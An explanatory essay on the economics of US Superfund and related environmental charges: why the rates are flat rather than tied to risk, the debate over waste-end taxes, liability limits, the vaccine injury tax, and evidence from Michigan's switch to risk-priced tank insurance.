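The IRS estimated that the environmental tax form took an average firm about 37 hours, including record-keeping. If a firm spent that long every quarter, at $100 an hour, the cost would be almost $15,000 a year. That is about 1% of the average tax payment on petroleum, 3% on chemicals and 12% on imported substances. The burden of the import tax was probably heavier than this, since importers had to know how foreign factories made their products. Fullerton counted 127 separate rates that the government had set to collect that $16.5 million.

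Fullerton concluded that slightly increasing an existing broad tax would raise the same money, spread the burden about as widely and avoid most of the paperwork. His argument is strong against Superfund's taxes on corporate income and imports, but weak against the petroleum tax, which has one rate and a few hundred payers. It is also weaker against the chemical tax now than when he wrote, because rates have since doubled, which should have roughly halved the paperwork cost per dollar of tax for a firm selling the same tonnage.

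### Taxes from the Gulf Coast, cleanups in the Northeast

Refineries and chemical plants are concentrated in a few states, while contaminated sites are more widely spread. *Superfund Taxes and Expenditures*, by McNiel, Foshee and Burbee, compares where the government collected the taxes with where it spent the money from fiscal 1981 to fiscal 1985. The table shows the four regions with the largest gaps between the two. The population shares are calculated from the paper's totals and per-person amounts.

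| Region | Share of taxes collected | Share of Superfund spending | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| West South Central, including Texas and Louisiana | 74.8% | 7.1% | 10% |
| Mid-Atlantic | 4.0% | 31.1% | 16% |
| West North Central | 1.1% | 14.7% | 8% |
| New England | 0.1% | 11.6% | 5% |

These figures record where companies sent the payments from, not who bore the cost, so they don't establish that Texas and its neighbours paid for cleanups in the Northeast. When a Texas plant passes on the tax in the price of plastic it sells to a Massachusetts factory, people outside Texas pay it.

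If companies had passed on the whole tax and every American had borne the same amount, the West South Central states would have borne about 10% of the tax and received 7.1% of the spending. New England would have borne about 5% and received 11.6%. Money would still have moved from the Gulf Coast to the Northeast, but the gap between the West South Central states' shares of the tax and the spending would have been about 3 percentage points instead of 68. The true gap was probably somewhat larger, because some of the tax may have reduced profits and wages near the plants.

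McNiel and colleagues also tested whether states with more pollution paid more tax. The amount of hazardous waste a state generated explained 17% of the variation in tax collections, and the number of sites on the National Priorities List explained almost none. Across 35 states, the value of petroleum refining explained 80%. Petroleum itself supplied only 15% of the tax in those years, so the link to refining probably reflects petrochemical plants near refineries.

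State totals are a rough test because waste crosses state lines and old sites outlast the firms that made them. The PAS site in Oswego, New York, is a more direct example. According to an EPA estimate that McNiel and colleagues cite, companies that paid no Superfund tax had disposed of 84% of the waste there. These companies produced hazardous waste without making the taxed products or using them in their processes.

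### Who ought to pay

Supporters of the taxes apply the polluter-pays principle to whole industries. They argue that when the company responsible for a site has disappeared, the rest of its industry should pay before ordinary taxpayers do. Congress used a version of this idea in 1980, when it divided the tax among groups of substances according to what investigators had found at waste sites.

The principle is harder to apply to old pollution because a company's owners change. Someone who bought shares in a chemical company in 1990 gained nothing from cheap dumping in 1960, and the shareholders who did gain may have sold their shares long ago. Fullerton and Tsang make this objection to CERCLA's retroactive liability, and it also applies to the taxes.

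Under a different proposed principle, the beneficiary pays. If a factory in 1960 saved money by dumping its waste, competition may have forced it to share some of the saving with customers through lower prices. Those customers would then have benefited from the dumping even though they had no part in it. On this view, it is fair for consumers to pay for the cleanup through higher prices, so passing the tax on to them is not a flaw.

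The Superfund taxes don't satisfy this principle very well either. By Fullerton and Tsang's results, the price increases were too small and fell on the wrong goods. Fullerton also acknowledges that the people who buy plastic today may not be those who bought it cheaply decades ago. A tax on current sales fits the principle best when the pollution is recent.

Companies with good records complain that they pay twice, once for safe disposal or their own cleanups and again through the tax. McNiel and colleagues point out that careful disposal may make such a firm less competitive by raising its costs, but does not lower its tax. When a careless competitor goes bankrupt, part of the careful firm's tax may go towards cleaning up the competitor's waste.

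Supporters can reply that at an orphan site, nobody responsible for the pollution is left to pay for the cleanup. If careful chemical companies paid nothing, the cost would fall on taxpayers who never made or sold the chemicals. This is a good reason to tax the industry, but not to charge careful firms as much as careless ones.

The complaint also involves less money than it seems to. Every American producer of ethylene owes the same tax per ton, so the market price can rise to cover it. A bill to clean up one company's old dump doesn't raise its rivals' costs, so the company usually can't recover that money from customers. Companies therefore have more reason to fear liability than the tax. Jerry Taylor, a critic writing for the Cato Institute in the 1990s, put Superfund's total cost to society at about $4 billion a year. The excise taxes raised about $880 million in 1995, or 22% of his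 estimate.

If customers bear most of the tax, the practical choice is whether people pay through the prices of fuel and goods or through general taxation. There is probably some difference in who pays, though Fullerton sees little. Poorer households tend to spend a larger share of their income on fuel and basic goods, while federal income tax takes a larger share from richer households. This difference is a modest objection to the Superfund taxes, at an average of $11 per household, but it would matter more for a tax large enough to cover the full cost of an industry's pollution.

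## Why the rates do not follow risk

A refinery that has never spilled oil pays the same 18 cents a barrel as one that leaks every year. A chemical maker owes $9.74 on each ton of benzene it sells, whether it burns its waste in a modern incinerator or buries it in drums. The condition of a tanker does not affect the tax either, because the tax is charged on the oil.

The tax rates vary from one chemical to another, mostly for reasons other than how dangerous each chemical is.

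### How Congress set the chemical rates

Congress first decided how much money it wanted, then set the 1980 rates to raise it. According to the Senate Finance Committee, the goal was a $1.6 billion program over five years, with $1.38 billion coming from the taxes. Petrochemicals would bear 65% of the tax, inorganic chemicals 20% and petroleum 15%, in proportion to the waste from each group at contaminated sites. By September 1982 the actual shares were close to these, at 66%, 18% and 16%, according to IRS figures.

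The evidence behind the split was weak. Carlson and Bausell (1987), in *Financing Superfund*, say that the rates were based on estimates of each feedstock's share of all hazardous waste, used as a proxy for the contents of the sites. Citing a 1984 EPA study, they add that the two did not clearly match.

Within each group, the rates vary little with how dangerous a chemical is. Ten of the 11 petrochemicals started at $4.87 a ton, half of today's rate. The ten included benzene, which causes leukaemia, and butane, the fuel in cigarette lighters. Mercury and nickel both started at $4.45.

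The committee's report doesn't explain why Congress taxed many compounds at lower rates than the elements, but most of these lower rates are close to $4.45 multiplied by the share of the compound's weight that comes from its main hazardous element.

| Compound | Main hazardous element, by weight | Share × $4.45 | Rate per ton in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Fluorine, 95.0% | $4.23 | $4.23 |
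| Lead oxide | Lead, 92.8% | $4.13 | $4.14 |
| Cupric oxide | Copper, 79.9% | $3.56 | $3.59 |
| Arsenic trioxide | Arsenic, 75.7% | $3.37 | $3.41 |
| Zinc sulfate | Zinc, 40.5% | $1.80 | $1.90 |

If this was the method, it measured how much arsenic or zinc a ton contained but treated a pound of arsenic as no worse than a pound of zinc. The rule does not fit every chemical; barium sulfide, for example, had a rate of $2.30, but the rule would give about $3.60.

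The cap of 2% of a chemical's wholesale price explains some of the other rates. Ammonia's rate of $2.64 a ton would be exactly 2% of a $132 price, and chlorine's $2.70 would be 2% of $135. This cap gives a cheap toxic chemical a lower rate than an expensive one.

Danger helped to decide which chemicals were taxed, but had little influence on their tax rates. Some exemptions were also unrelated to danger, such as the one for benzene made from coal, which is the same substance as benzene made from oil. Refineries produce xylene as a mixture of several forms, and companies disagreed about whether they owed the tax when they sold those forms separately. This dispute over definitions appears to have led to the refunds and the unusually high rate for xylene in the late 1980s. A Treasury official told the committee in 1985 that excluding the separate forms retroactively would mean refunding the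 tax already paid on them.

One of the 1980 House bills would have let officials adjust the charges. The Ways and Means Committee replaced that system with a fixed excise tax, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Superfund Legislation*. Under the system Congress adopted, only another act of Congress could change a chemical's rate, even if new evidence showed that the chemical was more harmful than previously thought.

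### Why Congress taxed raw materials

The main alternative was a waste-end tax, which falls on hazardous waste when a company produces or disposes of it. A company could lower its tax by producing less waste or, under some designs, by treating it more safely.

GAO's *State Experiences With Taxes on Generators or Disposers of Hazardous Waste* (1984) summarises why the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works preferred a feedstock tax in *Environmental Emergency Response Act* (1980). The committee reasoned that virtually all hazardous waste began as one of the taxed raw materials. The government could collect the tax from fewer than 1,000 companies, compared with 260,000 under a waste-end tax. Because the tax would apply at the start of production, its cost would pass through prices to every industry that used or disposed of hazardous substances.

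Later counts support the argument about the number of taxpayers. Carlson and Bausell count about 600 firms that paid the original taxes. GAO put the number of regulated waste generators at about 49,000 in 1984, far below the Senate's figure but still more than 80 for every feedstock taxpayer. Refineries and chemical plants already measured the barrels and tons they handled, so the government could begin collecting less than four months after the law passed. To charge by risk, officials would first have had to inspect and score thousands of plants.

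Another reason for a flat tax is that much of the damage was already done. A chemical company cannot prevent a leak from a dump that another firm filled in 1955 and abandoned. Taxing today's companies according to their own waste practices would not reduce the cost of cleaning up that site.

This is a good argument for a flat tax to pay for old sites, but it doesn't cover new ones. The Senate Finance Committee worried in 1985 that companies were still producing waste that could create more Superfund sites. The argument is weaker still for the oil spill fund, which Congress opened to pay for future spills. Setting that fund's tax by risk is difficult because the refiner who pays it is often not the company that spills. Most of the vessel spills above the liability limits involved ships that carried no oil as cargo, so even a charge that perfectly matched each refinery's risk would not have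 applied to them.

Flat taxes are also less likely to be challenged in court. Carlson and Bausell expected that if the most hazardous wastes were taxed at the highest rates, companies would sue over how the government classified their waste. A company taxed at a higher rate would save more by getting its waste reclassified.

The drawback of this simplicity was clear from the start. An EPA report that GAO cites called the feedstock tax a fairly reliable source of revenue, but said it created few or no incentives to reduce waste or manage it better.

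This is typical of federal environmental charges. Zupko reviewed 15 taxes, fees and funds in *Externalities as the status quo* and concluded that such charges are meant to recover the government's costs, not to reduce pollution. Two of the taxes do have rates that depend on harm or on a product's physical properties. The tax on inefficient cars rises as fuel economy falls, and the tax on ozone-depleting chemicals depends on their physical characteristics. In both cases the money goes to the general fund, so no cleanup program runs short if people stop buying the taxed product. Such rates are also easier to set because the government can test a car model or a chemical once and apply the result to every sale, which it can't do with a chemical plant's waste practices.

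### A flat premium for buried waste

CERCLA contained one small waste-end tax. From October 1983, disposal sites owed $2.13 for each dry ton of hazardous waste that would stay in the ground after they closed. In return, a separate federal fund would take over a site's entire liability if the site had closed properly and up to five years of monitoring showed no substantial likelihood of a leak.

The Senate Finance Committee compared this tax to an insurance premium, and as a premium it was very cheap. A site that buried 10,000 tons a year for ten years would pay $213,000 in total, while the average Superfund cleanup in 1988 cost about $25 million. The liability the government would take over also had no upper limit, since it could include medical bills, lost income, and pain and suffering.

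The premium was the same for a well-built site as for one that barely met the rules. The committee feared that operators who expected to hand over their liability would have less reason to build sites that lasted. It also saw that, because storage sites did not owe the tax, an operator could store waste for years, convert the site to a disposal site just before closing, and give the government the liability without having paid any tax.

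By September 1984 the tax had raised less than $5.9 million, and the fund had not taken over any site's liability. The committee voted to repeal both the tax and the fund, and in 1986 the U.S. Congress suspended the transfers of liability. A waste-end tax therefore does not necessarily follow risk. This one charged by the ton, as the feedstock tax does, and offered careless operators a better deal than careful ones.

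### The campaign for a waste-end tax

The Superfund taxes were due to expire in 1985, and by February 1984 members of Congress had introduced six bills proposing more ambitious versions. These bills would have taxed burying waste more heavily than safer methods such as recycling or incineration, and some would also have taxed the most dangerous waste at higher rates.

GAO estimated how much three of the bills would add to the cost of disposal. At the time, burying waste in bulk cost $33 to $83 a metric ton. H.R. 2627 would have added an average of about $97 a ton for the most hazardous category, roughly doubling the higher price and almost quadrupling the lower one. H.R. 4813 would have added the least, $10 to $30 a ton.

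The idea had wide support. In August 1984 the House voted 323 to 33 for a Superfund bill whose aims included a waste-end tax on land disposal, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 831*. The Reagan administration proposed its own version the next year. The Heritage Foundation's *The Many Hazards of a Mega-Superfund* objected that the administration's tax ignored the relative safety of disposal methods, so companies would still choose the cheapest one. The Christian Science Monitor's *It's time to mesh hazardous-waste strategy*, a 1985 opinion article, argued that a waste-end tax would encourage companies to produce less waste, but called it "no panacea".

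The most common objection to a waste-end tax was that its revenue would fall if it succeeded in reducing waste, which was a serious problem for a program with decades of cleanups ahead. Studies that Carlson and Bausell reviewed put first-year revenue between $300 million and $2.7 billion, depending on the design. Receipts could then fall by as much as half within five years as companies cut their waste or switched to untaxed methods.

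California had already partly solved this problem by setting its rates each year after companies reported their waste, aiming to collect a fixed total. When reported waste fell from 3.5 million tons in 1981 to 2.5 million in 1982, the state raised its basic rate from $6.52 a ton to $9.29. A federal tax could have worked the same way, but companies would have paid more per ton whenever others produced less waste.

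### What happened in three states

GAO examined waste-end taxes in New York, New Hampshire and California. None had raised as much as the state expected.

| State | First year of the tax | Expected revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | September 1982 to August 1983 | $10 million | $3.1 million |
| New Hampshire | July 1981 to June 1982 | $700,000 | Under $80,000 |
| California | 1981 | $10 million | $9.2 million |

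These shortfalls are weak evidence that the taxes reduced the amount of waste being taxed. New Hampshire based its forecast on a 1977 survey that defined hazardous waste so vaguely that much of what companies reported was not hazardous. Officials checked shipping records after three months and found that the tax was raising about what it should. In California, about 70% of the fall in reported waste came from one mining company that had begun storing its waste for recycling.

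New York's experience was more worrying. Disposal companies told GAO that they had lost business from other states since the tax began, and one estimated the loss at 25% to 33%. A state official suspected that some companies were falsely claiming to recycle. A national tax would have stopped companies from avoiding payment by sending waste to another state, but not from making false claims about recycling.

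The larger problem was a lack of information. GAO found that EPA's waste data were incomplete or unreliable, and that none of the three states could tell whether its tax had changed how companies handled waste. Some California companies had reported their waste in gallons or pounds instead of tons.

Feedstock taxes can also fall far short of their forecasts. The revived chemical tax at first raised 55% less than forecast, compared with 69% less for New York's tax. But the government knew which chemical companies to tax and what they sold, while it did not reliably know how much waste there was or where it went.

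### Illegal dumping

A company can avoid a waste-end tax by dumping its waste in a river or an empty field at night, which would create a new contaminated site.

State officials thought the risk of illegal dumping depended on the tax rate. The New York official responsible for the tax did not believe $12 a ton, his state's highest rate, was enough to cause illegal dumping, but he was firmly convinced that $75 a ton, the rate in two of the federal bills, probably would increase it. This was an informed guess, since nobody had measured the effect.

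GAO pointed out that if the most toxic waste carries the highest tax rate, companies save the most by dumping that waste illegally. Under any tax of this kind, matching rates more closely to risk strengthens the incentive to hide the most dangerous waste.

A deposit-refund system could give the same incentives as a waste tax without the enforcement problems, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. If a manufacturer paid a $50 deposit on each ton of solvent it bought and got $40 back when it delivered the used solvent to a licensed treatment plant, it would lose the $40 by dumping the solvent instead. The government would no longer have to find illegal dumpers, because companies that disposed of their solvent properly would come forward to claim the refund.

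A deposit-refund system would keep the main advantage of the feedstock tax, since the government would collect the deposit from a small number of sellers. Refunds would be harder to administer, because someone would have to check that each drum contained used solvent and not water, and because many production processes turn the original chemical into something else.

### Why Congress kept the feedstock tax

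In 1985 the Senate Finance Committee chose to study a waste-end tax instead of enacting one. It doubted that the revenue would be stable, and it worried about illegal dumping and abuse of recycling exemptions. It also feared that the tax would penalise companies that reported their waste honestly.

The committee also worried about trade. The feedstock tax was a small percentage of production costs, but a waste-end tax might be much larger, and it would raise costs for American factories but not foreign ones. Trade rules made this hard to fix. The United States could tax an imported chemical for the taxable ingredients used to make it, as the GATT panel confirmed two years later. But the waste left behind at a foreign factory is not an ingredient of the product, so an import tax based on it would probably have been harder to defend.

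The program needed far more money, but the committee thought that higher feedstock rates would damage trade, so it proposed a tax of 0.08% on manufacturers' sales, with a credit for what they spent on materials. Senator William Armstrong, who thought a waste-end tax might be reasonable, objected that the new tax did not depend on how much waste a company produced or how toxic it was. The House favoured a broad corporate tax, and the final law added one on corporate income, which was even less related to risk than the feedstock taxes.

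### A political explanation

Yandle (1989), in *Taxation, Political Action, and Superfund*, explains the design through what politicians and lobbyists stood to gain. This approach, called public choice, assumes that people pursue their own interests in politics as they do in business. Yandle was an economist at Clemson University and published the article in the journal of the Cato Institute, which favours small government.

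Yandle compares the Superfund taxes with the pollution tax that the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. Pigou's tax equals the harm that each extra unit of pollution causes, so a company pays less when it pollutes less. Yandle writes that under Superfund, the cleanest chemical firm pays the same tax per unit as the most "delinquent and vicious polluter".

In his view, few people with political influence want a tax like Pigou's. Companies that have already paid for pollution controls do not want to pay again for the pollution that remains. They may prefer strict technical standards, which can keep out new competitors. Many environmental groups dislike pollution taxes because they see them as selling permission to pollute. Members of Congress also gain more from detailed regulations, which they can adjust to suit particular industries and regions in return for support. A pollution tax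 becomes attractive only when it raises enough money to spend on things that voters and lobbyists want.

Yandle's best evidence is about the spending. The 1980 law required EPA to list at least 400 sites, about one for each congressional district, and to include each state's worst site even if it was not very dangerous by national standards. He also cites research that found EPA spent less where the risk to groundwater was high, although protecting groundwater was one of the main reasons for creating Superfund. Communities that wanted a cleanup paid nothing extra, so they had reason to ask for more.

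The 1985 debate also gives his view some support. A member of the Senate Finance Committee wrote that it was no coincidence that his colleagues found it easy to approve a $7.5 billion program when a very small tax on many manufacturers would pay for much of it.

The theory is less convincing about the flat rates than about the exemptions for fertiliser and coal. If members of Congress wanted favours to trade, a complicated tax with different rates for each plant would have given them more to offer than a uniform one. The House vote of 323 to 33 also suggests that a tax on waste had some chance of passing, although members could vote for it knowing that the Senate might not agree.

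Practical reasons explain the flat rates more directly than public choice theory does. Congress wanted money quickly, it could collect the taxes from a few hundred companies, and nobody had reliable data on waste. Public choice theory may help explain why Congress did not do more to get that data once the program was running.

Yandle warned that one program was not convincing evidence that politics always distorts pollution taxes. He also disclosed that his research had support from the Tobacco Institute, whose members had an interest in opposing excise taxes. That support is a reason to read the article carefully, but the weaknesses in his argument do not depend on it.

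### Where the law does consider risk

The tax does not vary with risk, but the liability limits in the Oil Pollution Act partly do. A ship's limit depends on its size, whether it carries oil as cargo and, for tankers, the design of its hull. In 2006 Congress set the limit for large tankers at $3,000 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume) for those with a single hull and $1,900 for those with a double hull, which puts a second layer of steel between the oil and the sea. The limit for ships that carry no oil as cargo was $950 per gross ton. Each category also has a minimum, and the Coast Guard has since raised the limits for inflation.

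The table shows what these rates meant for a ship of 30,000 gross tons after a spill that cost $80 million.

| Type of ship | Liability limit | Owner owes | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hull tanker | $90 million | $80 million | None |
| Double-hull tanker | $57 million | $57 million | $23 million |
| Cargo ship | $28.5 million | $28.5 million | $51.5 million |

The owner of the single-hull tanker had more to lose from a spill, which gave it a reason to be careful or to buy a safer ship. But the liability limits do not depend on the ship's age, its crew's training or its accident record. The distinction between hulls has also lost most of its importance, because the law generally barred single-hull tankers, the riskier design, from carrying oil in US waters by 2015.

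Many shipowners prove their financial responsibility through a guarantee from an insurer or similar company. A guarantor that may have to pay for a spill has good reason to examine the ship and charge more if it is badly run. To the extent that guarantors do this, their charges reflect some differences in risk that neither the liability limits nor the tax takes into account.

An owner's conduct gets its closest legal scrutiny after a spill. If the double-hull tanker's owner had been grossly negligent, it would lose its liability limit and owe the full $80 million instead of $57 million. This penalty depends on what the owner did, so nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. But the guarantee covers only the amount of the limit, and many ships belong to companies that own little else and could not pay the other $23 million.

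### The vaccine injury tax

Congress has tried varying a tax by risk in another compensation fund. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays people harmed by certain routine vaccines without requiring proof of fault. In December 1987, Congress passed a tax on each dose to finance the program, starting with sales in January 1988. The first rates differed greatly between vaccines, with higher rates for those that seemed likely to lead to more compensation.

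In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax on a combined vaccine against three diseases is therefore $2.25 a dose.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose from 1988 | Tax per dose from 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.06 | $1.50 |

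The first rates reflected the risks of the vaccines in use when Congress set them, and they soon went out of date. The older vaccine against pertussis, or whooping cough, caused more reactions than most others, and adding it to a diphtheria and tetanus vaccine raised the tax by $4.50. During the 1990s, manufacturers introduced a version that caused fewer reactions, but the tax code's definition covered both versions, so the tax on the safer one was still $4.56.

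The 1997 law also extended the tax to vaccines against hepatitis B, chickenpox and a form of bacterial meningitis. The program had little or no history of claims for these, so a separate rate for each would have been hard to justify. A single rate avoided that problem, but it raised the tax on a diphtheria and tetanus dose to 25 times its former level.

Vaccines were much easier to tax by risk than chemical waste, because Congress had only a handful of products to rate, all with close medical monitoring. Even so, the rates never varied with the manufacturer's conduct, so two companies that made the same type of vaccine owed the same tax per dose even if one had far better quality control.

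## What flat and risk-related charges do to incentives

A charge on a dangerous product can reduce harm if companies sell less of it because it costs more, or if they make each ton more safely. A flat levy can reduce harm only by cutting sales, while a charge that rises with risk also gives companies a reason to make the product more safely.

### Output and care

Suppose competing companies make a solvent for $20 a ton. Customers buy 60 tons a day at that price, and 2 fewer tons for every dollar the price rises. Each ton causes $10 of expected harm through leaks and spills, which the companies don't pay for. Precautions, or "care", would cost $3 a ton and cut the harm to $4. They are worth taking because they prevent $6 of harm for $3.

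Suppose precautions cost a company $3 a ton and the government adds a flat levy of $4 a ton. Beyond production costs, a careless company pays $4 a ton and a careful one pays $7, so companies skip the precautions. If the levy rises to $10, the totals become $10 and $13, and precautions still add $3. The levy doesn't affect this choice because a company owes it whether or not it takes precautions.

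A risk-rated charge equals the expected harm. For example, a careless company might pay a charge of $10 a ton, while a careful one pays $4 and spends $3 on precautions. Companies take care because it lowers their total cost from $10 a ton to $7.

| Charge per ton | Care? | Price | Tons sold a day | Expected harm a day | Net benefit a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | $20 | 60 | $600 | $300 |
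| Flat, $4 | No | $24 | 52 | $520 | $364 |
| Flat, $10 | No | $30 | 40 | $400 | $400 |
| Risk-rated | Yes | $27 | 46 | $184 | $529 |

Net benefit is what the solvent is worth to customers, minus the costs of production, care and expected harm. It excludes the charge, which only transfers money to the government.

The $4 levy matches the harm a careful company would cause, but no company is careful. The levy therefore raises $208 a day against $520 of expected harm, and a cleanup fund that relied on it would run short. A $10 levy covers the harm and is the best flat levy. It improves on no levy by $100 a day. The risk-rated charge improves on the $10 levy by a further $229 a day and lets customers buy more of the solvent.

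### Adding liability

Liability can make up for a flat levy if companies expect to pay enough of the harm they cause. Call their share of it *s*. A careless company then expects to pay 10*s* a ton, and a careful one 3 + 4*s*. Care is cheaper if

3 + 4*s* < 10*s*, which means *s* > ½.

A flat levy adds the same amount to both sides and leaves the threshold where it was.

A company with $60 million in assets that could cause a $100 million accident has an *s* of 0.6. Taking care saves it $3.60 a ton in expected liability, so it spends the $3. A company with $40 million in assets would save only $2.40, so it doesn't spend the $3. This is why judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they might cause, are hard to deter through liability. A liability limit also lowers *s*, as does the chance that nobody will trace the harm to its source.

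The threshold depends on the cost of the precaution. If a precaution costs $1 a ton and prevents the same $6 of harm, it is worth buying for any company that expects to pay more than a sixth of the damage. If it costs $5, the company has to expect to pay more than five-sixths. A poorly capitalised firm may therefore buy cheap precautions and neglect expensive ones.

A risk-rated discount adds to the effect of liability. If taking care lowers a company's charge by *d* dollars a ton, it saves the company money when 6*s* + *d* is more than 3. The company with $40 million in assets needs a discount of just over 60 cents a ton, so the government can change that company's behaviour without measuring its risk exactly. A company with no assets needs a discount of more than $3 a ton.

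If a company is already fully liable for the harm it causes, charging it for the full risk as well would make it pay for the same harm twice, and it might buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. The charge should cover only the part of the risk that liability does not cover.

For companies that can pay, liability has a practical advantage over any tax. Shavell argues in *The Corrective Tax versus Liability as Solutions to the Problem* that the government usually can't build every important cause of risk into a tax rate. A tax that leaves some of them out gives poor incentives. Strict liability requires a court to measure only the harm that actually happened.

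### Taxing the product instead of the pollution

*A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 2001) estimates how much a government loses by taxing a polluting industry's output instead of its emissions. It models a whole economy in which households buy a clean good and a dirty one. Firms make the clean good with labour alone and the dirty one with labour and emissions, and they can emit less by using more labour. The government already taxes wages at 40%, and when it adds an environmental tax, it cuts the wage tax to keep total revenue the same.

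A tax on emissions leads firms to switch to cleaner production (the substitution effect) and raises the price of the dirty good, so people buy less of it (the output effect). A tax on the dirty good has only the output effect.

In the main case, the dirty good takes up 30% of the economy's resources, and emissions account for half of its cost. A unit of emissions that costs a dollar to carry away does 30 cents of damage. The best emissions tax is 24%, less than the damage, because environmental taxes reduce what wages will buy and so discourage work, which the wage tax already discourages. If the government can tax only output, the best rate is 12%.

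The first small tax on emissions raises welfare more than twice as much as the first small tax on output. The authors' formula for an economy with no other taxes shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each tax adds 1% to the cost of the dirty good before firms adapt:

- Under either tax, people buy 0.7% less of the dirty good, which cuts emissions by 0.7%.
- Under the emissions tax, cleaner production cuts them by a further 1%.

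Emissions fall by 1.7% under one tax and 0.7% under the other, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. If there are no other taxes, the welfare gain is proportional to the fall in emissions, so it is also 2.4 times as large under the first tax.

The size of this gap depends heavily on how easily firms can replace emissions with labour. If they can't replace any, the two taxes are equivalent. Fullerton and colleagues say there is little evidence on this point, so "more than twice" describes a plausible case rather than any actual industry. They also leave out the cost of measuring emissions. The gap is therefore the most that better measurement could be worth, and a government that would have to spend more than that on inspectors should tax output instead.

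They also found that the government should still set the output tax high enough for the dirty good's price to reflect the damage, even though the tax is imprecise. The $10 flat levy in the solvent example follows the same logic. The Superfund chemical tax is well below that level. It is less than 2% of most chemicals' prices, so it probably does little to reduce sales.

### Michigan's fuel tanks

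A policy change in Michigan offers a rare test of risk pricing. In 1988 EPA required owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. They could buy insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon set up funds financed by a tax on fuel. A station typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or old bare steel.

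By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

The insurers' prices varied with age and construction. The table shows what three companies charged in 1997 for a typical station with three tanks.

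| Tank system | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, reinforced fibreglass | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| 1991, coated steel | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,320 |
| 1985, bare steel with corrosion protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
| 1975, bare steel without protection | Refused cover | $3,800 | $5,610 |

These differences were large enough to affect what owners bought. According to the paper's calculation from one insurer's 2004 prices, a double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. Under a state fund, the owner would have paid the extra cost and saved nothing in fees.

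Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. They fell furthest in Michigan.

| State | Leaks a year per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Michigan's annual leak rate fell by 1.53 percentage points more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across about 26,000 facilities, that is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per cleanup, avoiding those leaks saved about $400 million.

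The estimate is probably too high. It assumes that without the reform, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks as Illinois's, although Michigan had more room to improve because it started with more leaks and older tanks. If Michigan's rate had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5. The reform would then still have had a large effect, preventing about 2,000 leaks, worth some $250 million.

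Yin and colleagues traced about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois to stations that stayed open throughout. These stations cut their number of tanks by 16%, while similar stations in Illinois hardly changed theirs. Their number of tanks over 20 years old also held steady, while the number in Illinois rose by 31%.

The other half came from stations that eventually closed. The stations Michigan lost had leaked more, although it did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did. The solvent example does not show this benefit because all the companies in it are alike. A flat levy raises every station's costs equally and tends to close the least profitable ones, while risk-based premiums raise costs most for the leakiest stations.

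### How far to trust the Michigan result

An owner whose premium rises after a leak has a reason to hide it, so some of Michigan's improvement could come from owners not reporting leaks. The authors think this is unlikely because Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of its facilities each year, buyers usually test a site before they pay for it, and an owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day. An insurer could also cancel the coverage of an owner who hid a past leak. But the authors had no direct data on how many leaks went unreported.

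The records also lack installation dates for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana. These gaps add uncertainty to the figures on tank ages and on stations that stayed open, but they don't affect the count of leaks.

A more basic weakness is that only one state changed its policy. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for anything else that may have happened in Michigan in those years. The timing supports the study's interpretation, since the gap between Michigan and Illinois narrowed in 1996, the first full year of private insurance. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and the study calls for others to repeat the analysis there.

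Besides the change in price, some insurers in Michigan refused to cover the worst tanks, and some steered owners towards particular maintenance firms. A public fund could in principle do the same, but officials find it hard. William Foskett, an EPA official, said that states did not always use their power to refuse payment when an owner had broken the rules. Owners and legislators tended to see the money as an entitlement, and refusing it could leave leaked fuel in the ground.

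The result fits the theory on judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the damage they cause, since a serious leak can cost more than a small petrol station will ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines after a leak fail with the owners of such firms, and that these owners also ignore rules requiring them to manage the risk. Insurance can still work because the owner has to pay the premium before any leak occurs.

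### State taxes on hazardous waste

Congress rejected a waste-end tax, but by 1990, 31 states taxed companies for producing or disposing of hazardous waste. In *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Waste Generation and Disposal*, Sigman (1996) used differences in the states' tax rates to study how factories responded. She focused on chlorinated solvents used to clean metal parts. These solvents are toxic, and one, trichloroethylene, had been found at 42% of the sites on the National Priorities List.

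Sigman's *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Generation and Disposal* (1992), an earlier version of the study, describes the taxes in detail. Most states based their taxes at least partly on risk, either by taxing burial more heavily than safer methods or by taxing only burial. In 1989 the tax on burying a ton of solvent waste was about $170 in California, $112 in Vermont and 50 cents in Wisconsin.

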